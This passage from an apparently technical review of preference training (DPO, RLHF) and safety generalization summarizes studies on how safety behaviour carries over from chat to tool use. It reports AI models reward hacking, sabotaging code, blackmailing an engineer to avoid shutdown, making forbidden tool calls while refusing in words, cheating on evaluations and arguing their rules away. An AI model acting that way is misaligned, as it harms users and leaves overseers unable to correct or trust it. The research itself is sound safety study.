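The rejected option had a probability of only one percent, but the most likely option gained nine percentage points, mostly from options that training had not targeted. Training on a preference pair also raises the probability of the chosen response, which would cancel this side effect if the increase and the decrease applied at the same point in the same text. Once the two responses diverge, each later word follows different text, so the cancellation is only partial.

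To test this, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on the same small models. The chosen responses, the rejected responses and paraphrases of both became less likely. Paraphrases of the chosen responses fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected ones, so the preference spread to similar text. Most of the lost probability went to words the model already favored. The average log-probability of a sequence made from the model's top choice at each step rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. When probability is this concentrated, the model can start repeating phrases. Eight passes is a lot for DPO, and a shorter run would concentrate probability less.

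Training on both responses during SFT raised the probability of the rejected ones and reduced the effect. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's responses beat the ordinary model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the downward push on a rejected response's probability once it is already very low.

An added SFT term can keep the chosen response's probability from falling, but most of the gap between chosen and rejected responses can still come from lowering the rejected one's probability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combined DPO with such a term, and the reward implied by the model's probabilities stayed within 0.1 of zero for chosen responses and fell to −14.2 for rejected ones. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes squeezing in reinforcement learning that penalizes wrong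 answers, so it is not limited to DPO.

Similar responses can cause likelihood displacement even where squeezing should be weak, as in the refusal experiment. The models wrote the responses used in that experiment, and responses a model writes itself usually don't have very low probability under that model. Some papers, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), nevertheless treat squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon.

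If Olmo 3's SFT model was most likely to respond to a harmful request with a refusal, squeezing would have favored refusal under either labeling. That could help explain why the swapped labels had the larger effect. But on HH-Harmless, squeezing would have made the model safer, so it can't be the main reason the model became less safe.

### When links even out the changes

Suppose training pushes two behaviors by $d_1$ and $d_2$ in log-odds, and a link between them passes a fraction $k$ of each push on to the other. The behaviors then change by $d_1 + k d_2$ and $d_2 + k d_1$, and the difference between the changes is

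$$(1-k)(d_1-d_2)$$

A positive link makes the changes more even, and a negative one makes them less even.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of $k$. The researchers strengthened each of 24 traits in turn and measured the other 23, using two 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models and a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron. Their methods included SFT, prompting, and reinforcement learning with an AI judge's score as the reward, but not training on preference pairs. The other traits typically shifted by about a quarter as much as the target, in one direction or the other. With $k = 0.25$, a link would remove a quarter of the difference between two changes.

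Related traits are often positively linked. In all three models, narcissism, power-seeking and sycophancy tended to rise and fall together, as did agreeableness and caring about the user. Such links are also why many of Olmo 3's safety-related values fell together during DPO.

A negative link can reverse the intended effect on a behavior. Suppose the pairs push instruction following up by 1.0 and refusal of harmful requests up by 0.5, and the link between them is $k = -0.6$. Instruction following then rises by 0.7, but refusal falls by 0.1. Goodfire found a conflict of this kind in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, whereas the SFT model refused them.

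It isn't always obvious in advance whether training one behavior will increase or decrease another. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, SFT on examples of cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests. The links between behaviors also needn't be symmetric, although the formula assumes they are. The effect of training one trait on another predicted the reverse effect fairly well under reinforcement learning (rank correlation 0.56) but poorly under SFT (0.18).

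In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to test whether training a model on one value changes its other behaviors. They built preference datasets for 15 values and trained eight models on each. Models steered towards empathy, honesty or legality refused more harmful requests, while models steered towards creativity refused fewer, even fewer than models steered towards violence or deception. But the researchers also prompted the models to express the target value, and most of the increase in value expression came from the prompt. In Mistral's instruction-tuned model, DPO alone raised the average share of responses expressing the target value from 2.8% to 4.5%, while the prompt alone raised it to 42.9%. The changes in refusal may therefore come mainly from the prompts.

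Some side effects hardly depend on which behavior a developer targets. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, SFT on almost any trait moved Qwen3.5-9B back towards its base model, so that it refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user. The average side effect on each trait had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant on that trait. So the traits that earlier assistant training had changed most tended to move back the furthest.

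## Whether a change made in chat holds in other situations

The formula for the ideal result of preference optimization applies to each prompt separately, so training on harmful requests in chat does not directly constrain how the model handles the same requests when it can send emails or edit files. If the model processes both kinds of prompt in much the same way, a change made in chat will probably carry over. Otherwise, its behavior outside chat may stay the same or get worse.

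*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of training that fails to generalize. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on responses from two characters. "Alice" correctly answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The fine-tuned model played each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labeled A. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on identical questions labeled B.

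Only Alice's responses earned rewards, so the model came to respond as Alice almost every time, and Alice refuses whenever the label is B. This resembles the reweighting in the formula, applied to whole patterns of behavior instead of single responses. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately trained the model to depend on labels. Their result shows that success in training can cause failure elsewhere, but not that this is common.

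### Good behavior that returned only in chat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a less artificial case. Researchers at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of the company's own coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. RLHF with ordinary chat prompts restored good behavior in chat-like tests, but the misbehavior persisted in agentic tasks, where the model acts through tools.

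Using a wider variety of prompts in the RLHF stage reduced the problem, and so did preventing the cheating. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, also worked. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehavior.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced a similar gap with SFT in *Conditional misalignment*. They first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on code with hidden security flaws, which makes models misbehave well beyond programming. They then trained the same models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After this, the models could behave well on the standard test questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding data.

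Mixing the two kinds of data in one training run had the same result. GPT-4o trained on data with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 31.2%.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, again with SFT. It removed misbehavior on standard questions but left some on prompts that resembled the inoculating instruction. Less remained when the model had written its own training responses, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works. The method may therefore have left less of this misbehavior in Anthropic's training than in these experiments.

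### Refusals that depended on formatting

Preference training can also make a model behave differently between situations. DPO made OLMo 2 7B comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, but both the SFT and DPO checkpoints refused without that instruction. Xiao and Aranguri at Goodfire measured this compliance on 120 prompts from real conversations, with 100 responses to each.

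In one example, a user asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The SFT and DPO checkpoints both refused every time. When the prompt also set a word limit, the SFT checkpoint still refused every time, but the DPO checkpoint complied in 95% of its responses. A refusal test made up only of plain requests would have missed this difference. The 95% figure comes from one illustrative example, but the average compliance rate also rose sharply, and the effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

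To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently, measured the difference between the two responses in the SFT model's activations, and averaged it across the prompts. They then ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matched this average. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the prompt combined a harmful request with detailed instructions on tone or format, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one declined.

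They edited the data in several ways and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint each time.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with responses from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

This is good evidence that the pairs caused much of the behavior. The 84% may be slightly too high, because it comes from the most effective of several sets of four models the researchers tried. Swapping the labels slightly lowered scores on grade-school math, and both filtering and swapping slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

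The preference pairs don't fully explain why formatting mattered. When Xiao and Aranguri added the average difference to the SFT model's activations, that model also began to comply, but again only if the prompt contained a formatting instruction. So the SFT model was already more vulnerable on such prompts, and DPO turned that vulnerability into a change in behavior. Olmo 3's flattery about physics, which general sycophancy tests missed, is a similar case, but it depended on the subject rather than the format.

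### The same request with tools available

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool use by writing matched versions of 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was plain chat, and another gave the model tools for actions such as retrieving a patient's record or changing a grade. They used fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe. The last three columns cover only requests that the model refused in chat.

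| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all system prompts | Neutral system prompt | System prompt with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen3 and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen3 was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe tool call after refusing. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

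The tool version of each request also named specific tools, and this difference in wording could explain some of the gap. But *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found more violations with tools even on identical prompts that the model had refused in text, so wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

Gupta and colleagues also looked in the models' activations for a direction associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available. A weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the gap.

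Larger commercial models show the problem too. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with safety reminders in the system prompt, they found 219 cases in which a model refused in words but made a forbidden tool call. They scored only the final message for refusal, so some of these models may have looked up private records and then declined to share them, which would still be a privacy violation in many workplaces. Changing the system prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

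All three studies compare how finished models behave in different situations, so they can't show what the preference stage contributed. Anthropic's account of Claude 4, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It reports that nearly all of the company's harmlessness training at the time was chat-based RLHF without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly in chat, but in fictional agentic tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

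The researchers concluded that the main cause of this behavior was a gap in the safety training, rather than some part of training that had encouraged it. They suspect that in situations the safety training did not cover, the model fell back on patterns from pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better in one test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, which fits this explanation. Further harmlessness training also reduced the misbehavior, which would be surprising if that training had caused it.

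### Why refusal may depend on the first few words

One explanation for such gaps is that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) called this "shallow safety alignment". A shallowly aligned model refuses because it has learned to open with words like "I'm sorry". If the opening of a response already complies with the request, the model tends to continue much as it would have before safety training.

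Lyu, Cai and colleagues argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) that this follows from how models predict text. When SFT trains a model on a token with predicted probability $p$, it raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. The same factor appears in DPO. After "I'm sorry, but I", even a base model gives a refusal high probability. If the next token has a probability of 99%, the factor is 0.01, compared with 0.9 for an opening word with a probability of 10%.

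Their theorem assumes that after some point in a response, the model puts almost all its probability on a single token at each step. It also assumes limits on how sharply the model's predictions change with its parameters, and a learning rate low enough to restrict the total change over the whole run. Under these conditions, SFT and DPO leave the later predictions close to the base model's. Because the theorem restricts the total change, it doesn't show that the later predictions would stay close under longer or stronger training.

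The first assumption is much stronger than the evidence for it. Lyu and colleagues measured Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful instructions. For both refusals and harmful responses, the probability of the next token rose quickly after the first few positions but leveled off at around 50%. They acknowledge that this supports only a weaker version of the assumption. At 50%, each later token still gets a push of 0.5, and most responses have far more later tokens than early ones.

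Many of those later pushes may affect only the wording, which is where a second 2026 analysis helps. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that penalizes the harm done by a whole response. He proves that the training signal at position $t$ equals

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}\mid x, y_{\le t}],\; \nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

The first term is the expected harm given the response so far. If every possible next token leaves that expectation unchanged, the covariance is zero, even if the wording is very uncertain.

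Suppose a model is equally likely to start a response by refusing or complying, and that complying always causes harm. The signal for a choice between two options is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the difference in expected harm, so it is 0.25 at the start. If the model turns back only 0.1% of the time after it starts to comply, the signal for turning back is about 0.001, or 250 times weaker. This is the same problem as with other rare behaviors, but within a single response, because training has almost no examples of turning back to reinforce.

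Young's argument holds only if the outcome is settled early, though the model need not be certain of each word. If a response starts out harmless and becomes dangerous only in its final step, that step would get the strongest training signal.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes more general causes, such as early tokens receiving training signal from many later predictions because they influence all of them. But that is true of any text a model trains on, so it can't by itself explain why refusal in particular would be shallow.

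None of these analyses tests whether shallow training causes the gap between chat and tool use. Shallow training could contribute, because a tool call doesn't begin like a refusal in chat, so a preference for certain opening words may have little effect on it. It doesn't explain the OLMo 2 results as easily, since those responses were ordinary text with or without the formatting instruction.

### Evidence that preference training carries over

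Preference training has sometimes generalized better than SFT. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with SFT on LLaMA 7B, using GPT-4 to judge the responses. The models were trained to summarize Reddit posts, then tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. RLHF did better than SFT on both, but the two methods lost about the same amount of quality on the news articles.

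Kirk and colleagues also tested models trained to follow instructions. On a moderately different set of instructions, the drop in quality was again similar across methods. On a harder set, where each prompt contained several steps, quality dropped much less with RLHF. They call the results "mixed" once they account for how well each method did on familiar prompts.

The good results on news articles may be partly because the reward model also worked there. Its accuracy was 71.6% on news summaries, compared with 75.8% on Reddit summaries. In Anthropic's agentic tests, by contrast, results were worse when Kutasov and colleagues used the company's preference model to select training responses for ethical dilemmas than when they simply selected responses in which the model behaved well. They suspect that the preference model was poor at judging behavior in that setting. If a reward model misjudges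 a safe behavior in a new situation, preference training there is unlikely to reinforce that behavior.

Kirk and colleagues measured quality, not safety, so their results don't contradict the gaps in refusal. A model could write better answers to unfamiliar instructions and also comply with harmful ones more often. In more recent experiments by Dierking and colleagues, preference training on cultural values extended to subjects absent from the data, though the questions on those subjects had the same form as the training questions.

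Theory gives only limited reason to expect a change made in chat to hold in other situations. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the gap between performance on training prompts and on new ones. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so four times as much data would halve it. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features. Bounds of this kind normally apply to new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so they don't cover a move from chat to tool use.

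### Chat data that improved agentic behavior

Chat training with the right content can improve behavior in agentic settings. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4, mostly with SFT, and measured how often the model misbehaved in three fictional agentic scenarios.

| Additional training | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaved well | 15% |
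| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | about 1% |
| Chats advising users on ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same chats without a final rewrite to match Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The advice chats used 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the larger set of scenarios. They involved no tools, and the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Similarity to the test therefore mattered less than how well the responses explained the right course of action.

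The researchers also changed Anthropic's reinforcement learning on harmful chat requests. They kept the user's messages the same but varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools that didn't help with the request. Behavior in the agentic scenarios then improved somewhat faster. This change is closer to MacDiarmid and colleagues' remedy of more varied RLHF prompts, and the result suggests that simply leaving tools out of the training prompts had limited how far good behavior carried over.

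Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that the same chat data can generalize in different ways. They trained two copies of a Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a belief in affordability, and the second's to pro-American values. Both copies then went through identical SFT on the preferences themselves. Afterwards, the first favored affordable art and transportation, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions.

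They used the same approach for safety, with documents that explained why an AI should accept being replaced, followed by SFT on single-turn chats. Misbehavior in agentic tests fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. SFT on chats with written reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. With enough of those chats, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. These experiments did not use preference pairs, so whether the documents would help preference training as much is still untested.

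Agentic failures persist in newer frontier models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes such models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in test scenarios.

### What an evaluation has to vary

To find out whether a change that preference training made in chat also holds when the model has tools, researchers need to test the checkpoints from before and after the training in both situations. Suppose the trained model complies with 5% of harmful requests in chat and 50% when it has tools. The table shows two ways it could have reached these rates.

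| Situation | Before preference training | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40% | 5% | −2.5 |
| Tools, first possibility | 60% | 50% | −0.4 |
| Tools, second possibility | 95% | 50% | −2.9 |

In the first possibility, little of the change carried over to tool use. In the second, training had at least as strong an effect with tools as in chat, but the model behaved much worse with tools before training. The first model needs training that covers tool use, while the second may only need more of the training it already had. Gupta and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results fit either possibility.

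The prompts should differ in one respect at a time. Each plain request should be paired with versions that add a formatting instruction, change the system prompt, or add a list of tools, while keeping the wording of the request the same. The evaluation should also include prompts that resemble any suspect training data, since Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved mainly on those. Some prompts should require the model to discover the opportunity for harm while doing a task, because real agents won't always get an openly harmful request.

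The evaluation has to score actions separately from the final text, because a model can make a forbidden tool call and then politely refuse. It also needs harmless requests that require the same tools. Otherwise a model that rarely uses tools, like Command R, will look safe. Repeating the chat version shows how often a model that refused once would comply on a second attempt, and only a gap between chat and tool use that is larger than this can be due to the change of situation.

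Some test situations must stay out of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios similar to the blackmail test. In very different situations, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the blackmail-like scenarios.

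## Can preference training install safety dispositions?

A safety disposition is a tendency to act safely across situations, including ones absent from training. A model can refuse every harmful request on a test and still lack one, as the models that refused in chat but made unsafe tool calls showed. The skeptical argument is that preference training can't be relied on to produce anything broader than good test results:

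1. Preference training changes a behavior only on prompts where the responses differ in that behavior and the reward tells them apart.
2. The situations that matter most for safety are rare, hard to judge or missing from the training prompts.
3. What a model learns on other prompts doesn't reliably carry over to those situations.
4. Preference training therefore changes behavior in those situations by a small or unknown amount.

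The first premise is exactly true of the ideal optimum, where each prompt is a separate problem, but it is false of real models. Razin and colleagues lowered refusal by training on pairs in which both responses were refusals. Side effects like this don't refute the skeptic, though, because they can go in either direction. Suppose a model acts unsafely 10% of the time, and training lowers the log-odds of this by 3 on the prompts it covers. The unsafe rate on those prompts falls to 0.6%. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, training one trait typically shifted the others by about a quarter as much, up or down. If situations were linked as loosely as those traits, the unsafe rate on other prompts could end up at 5% or at 19%, so it is easier to defend calling the effect there unknown than calling it small.

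### Supplying the rare cases

If a model almost never acts safely in some situation, a developer can take the safe responses from another model. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) did this for tool-using agents. It tested them on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a second language model simulates the results of each tool call. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out a detail. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Refusing is often the wrong response to such requests, and in a task about dispatching firefighters it could be one of the least safe responses.

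All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tried tended to act at the first opportunity. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, guessed a dose of 1,500 mg and overwrote an existing order. On a safety scale from 0 to 3, the 19 models averaged between 1.2 and 1.8. They produced too few safe runs to train on, so Plaut added runs by OpenAI models, including GPT-5, which averaged 2.6. Each preference pair consisted of two runs on the same task whose safety scores differed by at least 2 points.

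DPO on these pairs made four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters much safer on held-out tasks, according to a grader that had not labeled their training data. After training, Qwen asked for the missing dose. Preference training can therefore make a rare safe behavior common, and the change can extend to new tasks.

However, the new tasks came from the same benchmark, and Plaut knew what kind of mistake to train against. Targeted pairs are a good answer to the claim that important cases are rare, but they don't help with failures nobody has thought of, because nobody can write pairs for them.

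Across all the training runs, the more safety improved, the more helpfulness fell ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on pairs chosen for both qualities followed the same trend, even though the data included runs by GPT-5.1, which scored 2.5 on safety and 2.6 on helpfulness. This might be because there were far fewer of these pairs.

### Giving the judge written principles

Human raters may disagree about hard cases or reward the wrong thing. Giving an AI labeler written principles should help, and in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* it produced a less harmful assistant than human labels did. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) showed where this approach works and where it doesn't by training OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favor America. The original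 model did not prefer those cheeses or favor America, so the last two rules made it easy to see whether training had worked.

This kind of training, called character training, aims at a consistent set of traits and values. Here it had three stages. The model first trained on synthetic documents about the rules, then went through SFT on answers the original model had written with the constitution in its prompt. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each answer against the constitution. The last stage is close to RLAIF, but the judge graded single answers instead of comparing two.

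The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. They gave fewer harmful answers to requests disguised as math problems, and they cheated less on short writing tasks whose prompts revealed an exploitable scoring rule.

Other results were worse. On Impossible-SWEbench, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the trained models cheated about as often as the original model. In an agentic test, models trained on two of Khursheed and colleagues' three versions of the constitution took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model. The rate of lying fell after training on the documents and SFT, but returned close to its original level after the stage with the AI judge.

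A judge can detect a preference for one cheese from a single answer. Recognizing a lie requires information about what the model believes, and recognizing cheating on a coding task may require inspecting the whole run. This difference could explain the pattern, though the paper does not test it. Written principles specify what a judge should reward, but they don't provide the information it lacks.

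### Relying on character for the missing cases

No developer can list every dangerous situation, so the best reply to the third premise is that a model can learn a character and apply it to situations it has never seen. The strongest evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who greatly reduced misbehavior in agentic scenarios by training on advice chats, but they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For reinforcement learning, Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jagadeesh and others, in which models trained towards beneficial traits resisted later harmful fine-tuning better than models given the same amount of other training.

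Khursheed and colleagues' own results are less encouraging, since the rule against gaming evaluations did not carry over to Impossible-SWEbench. The reasons given for the rules also made little difference. Models behaved much alike whether their constitution gave no reasons, said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, or derived the rules from American interests. Kutasov and colleagues and *Model Spec Midtraining* had both found that explanations improve generalization. The results may differ because of the explanations used. The last version told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, a reason that gives little guidance about what counts as harm.

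A model's trained character can make it behave well in new situations, so the third premise is too strong if it means that this never happens. But nobody can yet predict from the training data which situations those will be, so the premise's claim about reliability still holds.

### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

A disposition also has to survive whatever training comes next. Plaut tested this by giving the safety-trained agents a second round of DPO, this time on pairs chosen for helpfulness. If $S$ is a model's average safety score, the share of the safety gain that persists is

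$$\frac{S(\text{safety, then helpfulness}) - S(\text{helpfulness only})}{S(\text{safety only}) - S(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

For example, suppose safety training alone gives a score of 2.50, helpfulness training alone gives 1.40, and one followed by the other gives 2.32. The share is then (2.32 − 1.40) / (2.50 − 1.40), or 84%. The average across the four models at both settings of $\beta$ was also 84%, with individual results from 64% to 105%.

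The order of training mattered. When safety training followed helpfulness training, an average of only 11% of the helpfulness gain persisted in one setting and 4% in the other. The KL penalty can't explain this difference, because each stage used the previous checkpoint as its reference model.

Across the runs that Plaut used to build the pairs, helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$), so choosing the more helpful run would not have favored unsafe runs much. This explains part of the result. But choosing the safer run would not have favored unhelpful runs much either, and safety training still wiped out most of the helpfulness gain. Plaut has no explanation for the asymmetry and has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

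### Search training that eroded safety out of sight

Later training can erode safety even when it involves no harmful prompts. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) took Qwen and Llama models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests and trained them to answer factual questions with a search tool. They rewarded the models for giving the correct answer in the right format.

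After search training, the models' refusal scores on ordinary harmful requests stayed within one point of the originals'. The models often turned a request into a safe search, for example by looking up the legal consequences of money laundering instead of how to do it. When the researchers added a short trigger that made the models search before they could refuse, the safety of the search queries fell by up to 69% in Qwen models and 70% in Llama models, compared with the originals. Even without the trigger, the small Llama model sent harmful queries in 57% of cases, despite its high refusal score.

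Khursheed and colleagues suggest that character training survives later reinforcement learning when the new reward doesn't favor the opposite behavior. Such a conflict can be hard to see. In the search experiments, the questions were harmless, but the reward favored queries that closely matched the user's request, and a query that closely matches a harmful request is also harmful.

Yang's team repaired the damage by finding a direction in the models' activations that separated harmful queries from safe ones, then penalizing queries that moved towards the harmful end. This restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps, without lowering accuracy on the factual questions. But a developer would need to know about the problem first, and an ordinary refusal test would not have revealed it.

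Plaut's agents had learned safety in the same tool-using tasks that the later training used. That might be why their safety lasted better, but the two studies also differ in training method, models and measures.

### When the new reward favors harm

Later training sometimes directly rewards behavior that earlier safety training discouraged. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (April 2026) trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with rewards from simulated users. Half of these users were easy to exploit because they gave high ratings to responses that told them what they wanted to hear. One exploitable user wanted to take up smoking to stay thin, and Llama 3.1 8B learned to reply that the user would "be a fool not to try". The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated exploitable users than other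 users.

| Setting | Sign that a user was exploitable | Correlation of model size with extra harm |
|---|---|---|
| Life coaching | Described in the prompt | −0.84 |
| General advice | Only the user's writing style | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Only the user's writing style | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as life coaches but more harmful in the other two settings. Follow-up experiments traced the reversal to features such as the model's assigned role and how openly the prompt signaled that a user was exploitable. The measure may also contribute to the reversal, because a small model that can't recognize an exploitable user from writing style will treat everyone alike, so its score will be low however harmful its advice is.

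In the coaching setting, a safe response could earn as much reward as a harmful one, and the larger models mostly found the safe ones. Safety training was easier to follow there because the model could do so without losing reward. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful. For example, correlations between scores on a jailbreak test and the extra harm ranged from −0.09 to +0.21.

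Eshuijs and colleagues also found that learning only from its own responses partly protects a model. The sampling limit applies to rare harmful behavior too, and training on responses from other sources removes this protection.

In a harsher test, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their character-trained models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems and penalized them for harmful answers to plain requests. After 60 steps, the rate of harmful answers to the rewritten requests had risen from 8% to 82% in the original gpt-oss-20b and had reached 60% in the character-trained models. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65%.

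The slower rise may not mean that the character resisted training. The original model's log-odds rose by 4.0 in the first 60 steps. The character-trained models began with a lower rate, and if that rate was below about 3%, their log-odds rose by at least as much. Training on a constitution without the rule against harm slowed the rise about as much as training on one with the rule, which is further evidence against resistance.

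The models seemed to retain their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". This was true of only 34% of the original model's harmful answers. A safety disposition may therefore survive as a set of principles but do little to restrain a model that has learned to argue that they do not apply. Such arguments could still alert a developer who reads the reasoning.

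Training on coding tasks that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. The original model's cheating rate on one benchmark rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. But on the short writing tasks they cheated about half as often as the original, so the character partly survived outside the behavior that training rewarded. These results come from a single 20-billion-parameter model, with one character-training run for each constitution.

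Other evidence on persistence is mixed. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Schoen and others (2025) found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further training for capabilities. Korbak and others (2026) found that some effects of alignment documents disappeared under such training, and Baines and others (2026) found that a small share of conflicting data could erase them.

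### Acting before preference training

If preference training mostly reweights behaviors a model already has, a developer could instead change which behaviors it has before that stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI. For a third, they added synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the data.

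The researchers then had each model choose between two actions in scenarios about deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. The base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the one trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. Those documents covered the same scenarios as the questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching documents.

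All the models then went through the same SFT on about 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs. The table compares these results with those of the two SFT studies from Anthropic.

| Intervention | Misaligned without it | With it | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing AI discussion from pretraining | 45% | 31% | −0.6 |
| Adding text about well-behaved AI to pretraining | 45% | 9% | −2.1 |
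| SFT and DPO after ordinary pretraining | 45% | 34% | −0.5 |
| Adding the text, measured after SFT and DPO | 34% | 9% | −1.7 |
| SFT on advice chats, Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | about 1% | −3.3 |
| Explanatory documents and then SFT, Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 5% | −3.7 |

The 34% and the 9% after DPO come from tests with a system prompt instructing the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The prompt lowered the misalignment rate, so SFT and DPO alone did even less than the third row suggests.

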